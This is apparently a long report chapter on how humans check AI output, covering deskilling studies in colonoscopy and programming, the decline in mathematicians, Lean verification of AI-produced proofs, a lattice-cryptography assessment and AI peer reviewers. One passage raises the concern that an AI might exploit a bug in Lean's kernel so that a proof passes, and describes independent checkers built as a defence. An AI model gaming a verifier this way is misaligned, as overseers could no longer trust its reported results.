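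News about AI also contains errors. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, opens by reporting that the service fails to direct users to seek medical attention in more than half of emergencies. Jia and colleagues describe the same result as under-triage, which also covers telling someone to see a doctor in a day or two when they should go to hospital now. That advice is still dangerous, but it does direct the user to medical attention. To compare news articles and AI answers fairly, the broadcasters could collect both on the same questions, remove the bylines and formatting, and have the same journalists grade them.

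## Evidence that human checkers are losing skill and numbers

The journalists who graded the assistants' answers could do so because they had spent years reporting the news. If AI takes over the work that gives people this knowledge, fewer people may be able to check its answers. People who worry about this often conflate three claims: that experts lose skills they had, that newcomers never acquire them, and that fewer people enter or stay in the work. "Deskilling" usually covers the first two.

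Losing a skill, never learning it, and a decline in the number of checkers each require different evidence. To find out whether a cardiologist has lost skill, researchers have to test the same cardiologist before and after using AI. A student who never learned to read a trial has no earlier score, so researchers have to compare that student with others who learned without AI. Researchers can detect a decline in numbers only by counting people, because a profession could lose half its members while the rest stayed as skilled as ever.

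### Doctors who had got used to AI

The main evidence that experts lose skill comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI in these studies marks suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. It is not a language model and does not explain anything.

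Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. The two lead researchers told GI & Hepatology News that they had not expected such a large and consistent drop.

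Nobody randomised the before and after periods, so anything else that changed between them could be the cause. For example, the centres' workload rose from 795 to 1,382 examinations after Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

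Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect what they found. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the doctors had found without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors who already work less well without it after using it. That is possible, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered both figures. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become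 cancer, hardly changed, but they were rare, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

Two other studies did not find a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Such polyps are quicker to record than adenomas because they can be counted without a laboratory test.

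| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after it was introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Share of examinations that found an adenoma (Poland) or a polyp of at least 5 mm (Norway).*

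Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, however, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The study makes a loss of that size less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A difference in study design could also reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less watchful without losing any ability. That would be easier to reverse, but it would still matter to patients examined without AI.

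The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) fits this explanation less well, because its doctors also kept switching between working with and without AI. Their hospital had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 examinations, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. However, the study covered a single hospital, and doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill.

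### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

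Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that programmers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those without one. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was largest on the questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails, which is the skill in the quiz closest to checking an AI's work. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to debug. People who never struggle with a task may therefore miss the practice they need to notice a machine's mistakes.

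How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
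| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows all asked for explanations or asked about concepts. They averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no assistant. The other 12 averaged about 33%. In this experiment, low scores were associated with letting AI do the work, and AI explanations seemed to do no harm.

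That comparison is much weaker than the main result. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, but people chose how to use it. Those who asked how the code worked may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, and might have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from only two people.

The main result is limited too, because the quiz came straight after the task and so measured what people had picked up in half an hour of working as fast as they could. A programmer who uses Trio every day for a year might catch up. The experiment also found no slowdown and measured knowledge of a single package, so it doesn't prove that AI makes its users "slower and dumber", a reading Goedecke complains about in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. However, Anthropic expects newer tools that write whole programs with little human input to reduce learning further.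 Anthropic sells such tools, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

The programmers who used the assistant scored lower, as did the Turkish students who had practised with ChatGPT. Those students did not realise they had learned less, but the programmers rated their own learning lower than the others did, and people who know they have missed something can go back and learn it.

The results for the less experienced doctors in Norway are more encouraging. They found more polyps while they had AI, and when they later worked without it, they did no worse than before they had it. But by then they were about a year and a half further into the study, and no comparable group trained without AI over the same period, so they might have improved more without it.

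### Mathematicians who expect to leave

Even if every expert kept their skills, there could still be too few of them. In autumn 2026, after AI had solved a series of long-standing problems in mathematics, three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

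More than three-quarters of respondents to an MIT mathematics department survey said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation to do research, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, but many paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this spending mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

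These answers are about what people expect, and nobody yet knows how many will leave. The 70% figure also doesn't show how far each person's chance of staying fell. If it fell by 10 percentage points for everyone in that group and their estimates were right, seven more people in every 100 would leave, which would be hard to notice in a department of 40 students. If it fell by 50 points, 35 more would leave, which would change the field.

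The respondents may not be typical either. The survey began as a questionnaire for the researchers' own department and spread from there, and people worried about AI are probably more likely to respond. The timing also matters. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley two days after OpenAI announced in September that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that they might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist". The audience was angry. Students who answer a survey in such a month may feel differently a year later, although AI has since solved even bigger problems.

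Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, are more hopeful about jobs. They point out that donors have endowed many posts specifically for mathematics, universities change slowly, students will probably still want human teachers, and mathematicians who leave academia have usually found good work. Some of those who leave may still check AI's mathematics for a company or a government agency, so counting only academic posts could underestimate how many human checkers remain.

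### Reviewers and science journalists

The family doctor with the drug trial depends less on mathematicians than on the peer reviewers who read medical papers and the journalists who question press releases. The survey covers neither group, so its 70% figure cannot be extended to them.

Reviewers can become scarce even if none of them leave, because AI also helps people write more papers. The average number of reviews each person has to write is

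reviews per reviewer = papers × reviews per paper ÷ reviewers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 papers a year, three reviews per paper and 500 reviewers, so each reviewer writes six reviews. If the number of papers doubles, each has to write 12. If a tenth of the reviewers also leave, each has to write just over 13. Most of the extra work in this example comes from the additional papers. The potential for such growth in papers is most obvious in mathematics, where Etingof and Gerovitch say that a model can produce a decent result within an hour.

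Reviewers can also use AI. If it halved the time a review takes, those 13 reviews would take about as many hours as seven do now. Their quality would depend on how accurate the AI is and whether the reviewers still read the papers. A reviewer who has a model write the whole report is in much the same position as the programmers who had AI write all their code.

A fall in the number of science journalism jobs would by itself be poor evidence about AI, since newspapers were losing advertising to the internet long before chatbots existed. It would still matter, because a general reporter can rewrite a press release but may not know which outside scientist to call about it. If that reporter asks a model instead, the story may be clearer but still lack an independent check.

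### Why losing a skill might not matter

People have given up many skills to machines without regretting it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter about the Polish study of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to something else, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots, and think it becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the machine is off or wrong.

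A calculator is almost never wrong, so hardly anyone needs long division to catch its mistakes. Autopilots are also reliable, but a pilot sometimes has to take over at short notice. In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, three of the Polish study's researchers cite evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. They also describe their own study as generating hypotheses, not definitive proof.

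AI explanations are less reliable than calculators, but a lower error rate can make up for weaker checking. If doctors went from catching 50% of a model's errors to catching 40%, about the same relative drop as in Poland, the model would have to make a sixth fewer errors to leave patients no worse off. A single new version may well achieve that. But the remaining errors could be harder to catch, and a lower error rate doesn't help a doctor who has to read a trial without AI.

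AI might also train experts faster. It can answer a student's questions at any hour, and the programmers who asked it about concepts learned about as much as those who worked alone. In several of the tutoring trials, students made gains when they had to attempt the problem first. None of this shows that AI trains competent specialists sooner, because the longest of those trials lasted two years and medical training takes much longer.

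Some people think checking research takes different skills from producing it, so experts can safely lose some of the skills needed to produce it. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to spend less time competing to prove theorems and more time understanding, interpreting and checking what AI produces. They would hire and train people through talks, discussions and oral examinations, because a published paper no longer proves that its author can do mathematics. They are describing a future they would like for their own profession, and they don't test whether people can learn to judge proofs without having written many.

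Whether checkers need experience doing research probably depends on the error. A doctor can find out whether a trial included anyone over 75 without having run one. It is harder to notice that the researchers changed their main outcome halfway through, and someone who has designed a trial is more likely to think to look for that. The programmers' debugging results suggest that doing the work helps people find faults in it, at least while they are still learning.

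### What long-run data could show

None of these studies measured whether people have become worse at comparing an explanation with the research behind it, though the debugging questions come closest. Evidence of skill loss is limited even for medical skills in general. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one.

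Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in explanations of trials and measuring how well doctors distinguished wrong explanations from right ones. They could repeat the test every year, with and without AI, at hospitals randomly assigned to introduce AI explanations at different times. If doctors got worse without AI but caught as many errors as ever with it, that would support van de Sande and colleagues. If they got worse both ways, they would be losing the ability to supervise the model. Trainees at hospitals that adopted AI later would show how much people learn without it. Comparing them with trainees at hospitals that adopted it earlier would show whether those who learn with AI reach the same standard sooner or never reach it.

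Keeping AI out of the comparison group would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens. A hospital would struggle to record its trainees' screens for five years.

Data on the number of checkers would be easier to get. Universities know how many doctoral students finish and often what jobs they take, and could compare those who graduate in 2027 and 2028 with earlier years. Journals know how many invitations it takes to get one review, and how long reviews take. If invitations per review rise fastest in the fields where AI has most increased the number of papers, the shortage of reviewers is probably real, regardless of what young researchers say about their plans.

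## Mathematics, physics and cryptography in 2026: what was checked and by whom

In mathematics, a computer program can do part of a reviewer's job. A reviewer reads a proof line by line and sometimes misses a mistake. In formal verification, a person or an AI rewrites the proof in a language a program can follow, and the program checks that every step follows the rules of logic and rests only on stated assumptions. Most mathematicians who do this use a program called Lean. The rewriting used to be very slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that it took about 20 work-years of human labour for one theorem, on the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI rewrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in this way in 11 days.

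When someone hears that an AI has proved a theorem, three things have to be right: the proof must be valid, the formal statement that Lean checked must mean the same as the English sentence in the announcement, and the explanation must convey the idea of the proof and its consequences. Lean checks only whether the proof is valid.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets customers overdraw, and someone translates this as "the balance minus the withdrawal is at least 0", using natural numbers for both amounts. Lean will accept a proof, because the statement is true of any two natural numbers. But the proof doesn't show that the software prevents overdrafts, because if a customer with €3 withdraws €5, Lean's subtraction gives 0 even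 though the customer is €2 in debt.

Some mistranslations are easier to catch because they make the theorem false, so Lean would reject any attempted proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. His version looks right but is false, because it allows zeros and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistranslation that weakens a theorem is harder to catch because it only makes the proof easier.

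In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its AI, a little under half of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper could easily assume it does.

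Even experts can struggle to tell what a formal statement means. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the statement alone requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false.

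### The Riemann hypothesis, proved without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge published a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean code, but no paper.

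Volunteers checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. They certified both the proof and its statement in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was easy to check because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a version that specialists had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people also ran the code and got the same result.

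Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors and that its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard assumptions. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an Anthropic product helped to check an Anthropic employee's proof. This matters little because the result came from the proof-checking programs, which other people also ran.

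Proof checkers can have bugs. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, to check every proof, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding mistakes in it. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Volunteers ran it on the Riemann proof alongside several checkers by other programmers, so a single bug could not have made them all accept a false proof.

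The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Three papers in OpenAI's October release, none with Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error. If the three retractions had fallen at random, all would still have been in papers without Lean code about one time in five. The better reason to trust Lean is that several independent programs check every step. A retraction count would also miss a valid proof of a statement weaker than the one in the paper.

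Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. The Riemann proof had passed the first two checks by 21 November, but there was hardly any explanation to check.

### A proof that specialists have read

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, announced two weeks earlier, went through all three checks. The conjecture concerns how much faster a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit at a time, while a quantum computer can spread a single query over many positions. If the string has a hidden repeating pattern, the quantum computer may need exponentially fewer queries. Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers, relies on such a pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum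 computers could have as large an advantage on random strings.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the start-up whose AI system found the proof, explains the mathematics. After *T* looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree of at most 2*T* and a value between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives the example

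*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes *f* by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02.

The conjecture is that unless the polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore read an influential bit, fill in its value, find the next one and continue until the remaining bits hardly matter. It can then estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes. The number of bits it must read grows like a fixed power of *T*, so the quantum computer has no exponential advantage on nearly all random strings.

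Lean accepted the AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Four specialists at Stanford and MIT, who had proved a special case in August, also read the proof and wrote their own exposition. Aaronson (2026) linked to their exposition in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, days after the announcement. He had not yet understood the proof and no longer considered himself an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the result because of the Lean certificate and because people he trusted had understood the proof, which is the kind of reason Hardwig thought a layperson could have.

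The result still reached many people in a misleading form. The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions about random inputs and does not affect Shor's algorithm, but Aaronson complains that a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". This overgeneralisation, made here by a human expert, is the same as applying the results of a trial of middle-aged patients to everyone. PSI's account, which Aaronson recommends, clearly states that the theorem applies only to random inputs.

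In September, OpenAI's AI showed that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A short account may omit this condition too. The case with no outside force was still open when Aaronson (2026) wrote about the result a week later in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He thought that probably no human had yet read and understood the 166-page solution.

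### The physicists who tested the theorem

In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that its equations define a consistent mathematical object. Physicists use the theory to describe the strong nuclear force. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), by 4 gravitons, explains the result for lay readers. Five outside experts, led by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine the proof before its release.

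In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee describes the hard question as "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Lean could confirm the proof, but the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the object in it was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. Without people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, a valid proof of a slightly weaker theorem might have been presented as a proof of the stronger one.

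The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on. Lean doesn't check this, since a proof can be valid without citing anyone. Missing credit is unfair to the earlier researchers and makes the proof harder to understand, because readers don't know where to find the ideas behind it.

Many mathematicians objected to the committee keeping the proof to itself while it worked. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported in early November that the committee hoped to release the Lean version within a week, but that the 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematics would take longer. On 25 November, the committee released everything it still had, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful because the material can then be published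 with an account of what it establishes, but it now wants physicists as a whole to set that policy, rather than the group that applies it. A delay protects readers from a misleading first account, but only five people can look for mistakes until it ends.

### Proofs that are hard to read

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, under standard assumptions, computers cannot efficiently find even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Its citations were often irrelevant or confusing, and it used earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not rule out that approach.

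Moshkovitz asked an AI model, Astra, what one part of the construction was supposed to guarantee, and Astra assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a blogger who thought most or all of OpenAI's papers were hard to read, even for experts. The blogger added that a colleague had asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games paper and got one. AI can therefore write a clearer account of the same proof, at least when an expert asks for one and can judge the result.

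In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who often uses AI in his research, describes similar faults. A model may spend several paragraphs on elementary details and then mention the main idea only in a passing phrase. It may also add a condition without saying so, or apply a theorem where it doesn't hold. He finds that a model can surround one such mistake with so much sensible mathematics that spotting it takes real expertise.

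These are experts' impressions, and nobody seems to have counted the errors in AI-written expositions of the new proofs. Moshkovitz was also reacting on the first evening to a paper OpenAI had released as a record of the proof, not as an introduction. Human mathematicians write unreadable papers too. But Lean cannot detect the best-documented faults here, which are irrelevant citations, missing credit and unexplained steps.

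### The lattice papers and the engineers who had to act

Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a result about encryption may require thousands of engineers to decide within days whether their systems are safe. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids. It is the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to protect data even from future quantum computers. Organisations around the world are now moving to these standards.

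Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) cites a report that researchers had been speculating for days about a "bombshell" in encryption. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. The panel's account came out on the same day as the papers, so engineers had an independent explanation from the start.

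CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind used in both standards. As the lattices grow, the computation the attack needs rises much more slowly than experts had expected. But against the current standards, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

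An engineer could easily misread the formula for the attack's cost. For lattices with a fixed number of components, the cost grows roughly as

*n*^(*c* × log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each component and *c* is a constant that the usual notation leaves out. ML-KEM uses *n* = 256. With logarithms to base 2 and *c* = 1, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, a number small enough to alarm any security engineer. But CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. The omitted constants make the difference between an emergency and a theoretical advance.

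If *n* doubled to 512, the exponent in the formula would rise from 64*c* to 81*c*, about a quarter more. It would double for an attack whose required computation grows exponentially. Making the components larger would therefore add much less security than expected, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by using more components and keeping *n* at 256. Lean could confirm a theorem about how the required computation grows, but explaining what the theorem meant for these systems took someone who knew how engineers build them.

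CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace one cryptographic method with another. It expects the attack to improve soon, so its assessment may soon be out of date. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it needs.

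A day later, Ryan (2026) published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, which explained to engineers who used the standards, or planned to, that the attack did not break them. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Engineers therefore had a reliable answer from outside experts on the first day and an official one on the fourth.

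On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but wanted a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

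Someone who confused the two stories might conclude that AI had broken the new standards and decide to keep their older encryption. That would be a mistake, because some of the cryptography now protecting the internet has the newly found weaknesses.

Independent experts could not determine which systems had the weaknesses because neither the government nor the companies had said. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the official advice because the new methods are relatively untested. The privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the lack of solid information led to panic, and that cryptographers should be briefed and allowed to talk. Secrecy may give organisations time to protect themselves before attackers learn the details, but it also leaves a model with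 no published facts to summarise when asked which systems are affected, so the model may offer a plausible guess.

### Whether people still need to understand the proofs

Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares such proofs to a chess program that beats every human although nobody can read its strategy from its internal numbers. People accept a program if it works, but mathematicians have usually expected a proof to explain something as well. Hales puts more weight on reliability because science and civilisation depend on mathematics.

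In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a former research mathematician, argues that the real product of mathematics is understanding. One of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions, and other mathematicians later used the definitions more than the theorem. But the profession has mostly rewarded people who prove hard theorems. He quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". If machines can prove theorems easily, explaining them becomes a larger part of the remaining work, and universities have seldom hired people to explain theorems.

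Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that people also have to decide which mathematics is worth doing. He thinks a society cannot govern machines that do most of its thinking if everyone defers to them, so it needs mathematically trained people in government and industry as well as universities. Young researchers who leave academic mathematics could still do some of that work.

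All of these writers have spent years learning to understand mathematics, so they have an interest in that understanding remaining valuable. Many people who apply mathematics, such as engineers, can rely on a correct theorem without knowing why it is true. But in both the Yang–Mills and lattice cases, somebody had to understand the subject well enough to say what the theorem covered. A few such people can serve thousands of users if they have access to the details and time to read them.

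AI may also let more mathematicians check their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI to verify his papers in Lean, and he has published instructions for others who subscribe to a leading model. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale verification but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

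When a model gives Idrissi a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find flaws in it and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because different models can make the same mistakes. He would trust a system more if good evidence showed it made fewer errors than people on a particular task. Even then he would want regular independent checks, since an update or a new subject could change how well it works.

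## Tests of AI systems and mixed teams as checkers

When Idrissi asks other models to find flaws in a mathematical argument, he also reads it himself. Many applied users can't do that, so they need to know how much an AI checker catches on its own. The simplest AI checker is a second model that reads a text, lists possible errors and quotes the passages it relies on. Someone then decides which objections to accept. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on scientific papers, with AI models as peer reviewers.

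### AI peer reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews, and the papers' authors had posted their original manuscripts, so the AI models could review the same version that the human reviewers had. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each wrote up to five criticisms per paper. They could open each paper's supplementary files and code and search the web, but not the publisher's site.

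Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. They decided whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it mattered and came with enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
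| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their criticisms met all three standards. Only GPT-5.2's lead on that measure was statistically significant. The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI reviewers, although Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider it a handicap. Human reviewers made nearly nine on average, and listing typing errors as well lowers the share of criticisms that are important. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as highly as the best human one 49% of the time.

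The AI reviewers were especially good at laborious work. Scientists praised them for checking statistics and for reading the authors' code. One scientist admitted rarely reading the code because it takes so long. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct.

But the three AI reviewers together missed more than half of the human reviewers' criticisms, including 41% of those that met all three standards. Human reviewers also miss a lot, with one typically raising only 26% of another's points. The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know what is normal in a field, much as Collins and colleagues would expect. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing details that the CERN laboratory keeps internal.

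AI reviewers also sometimes claimed that a paper lacked something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-pollution study for not correcting a known bias in its climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave the equation. This is a more serious fault in a checker of explanations, because a checker that overlooks such a passage may reject a faithful explanation.

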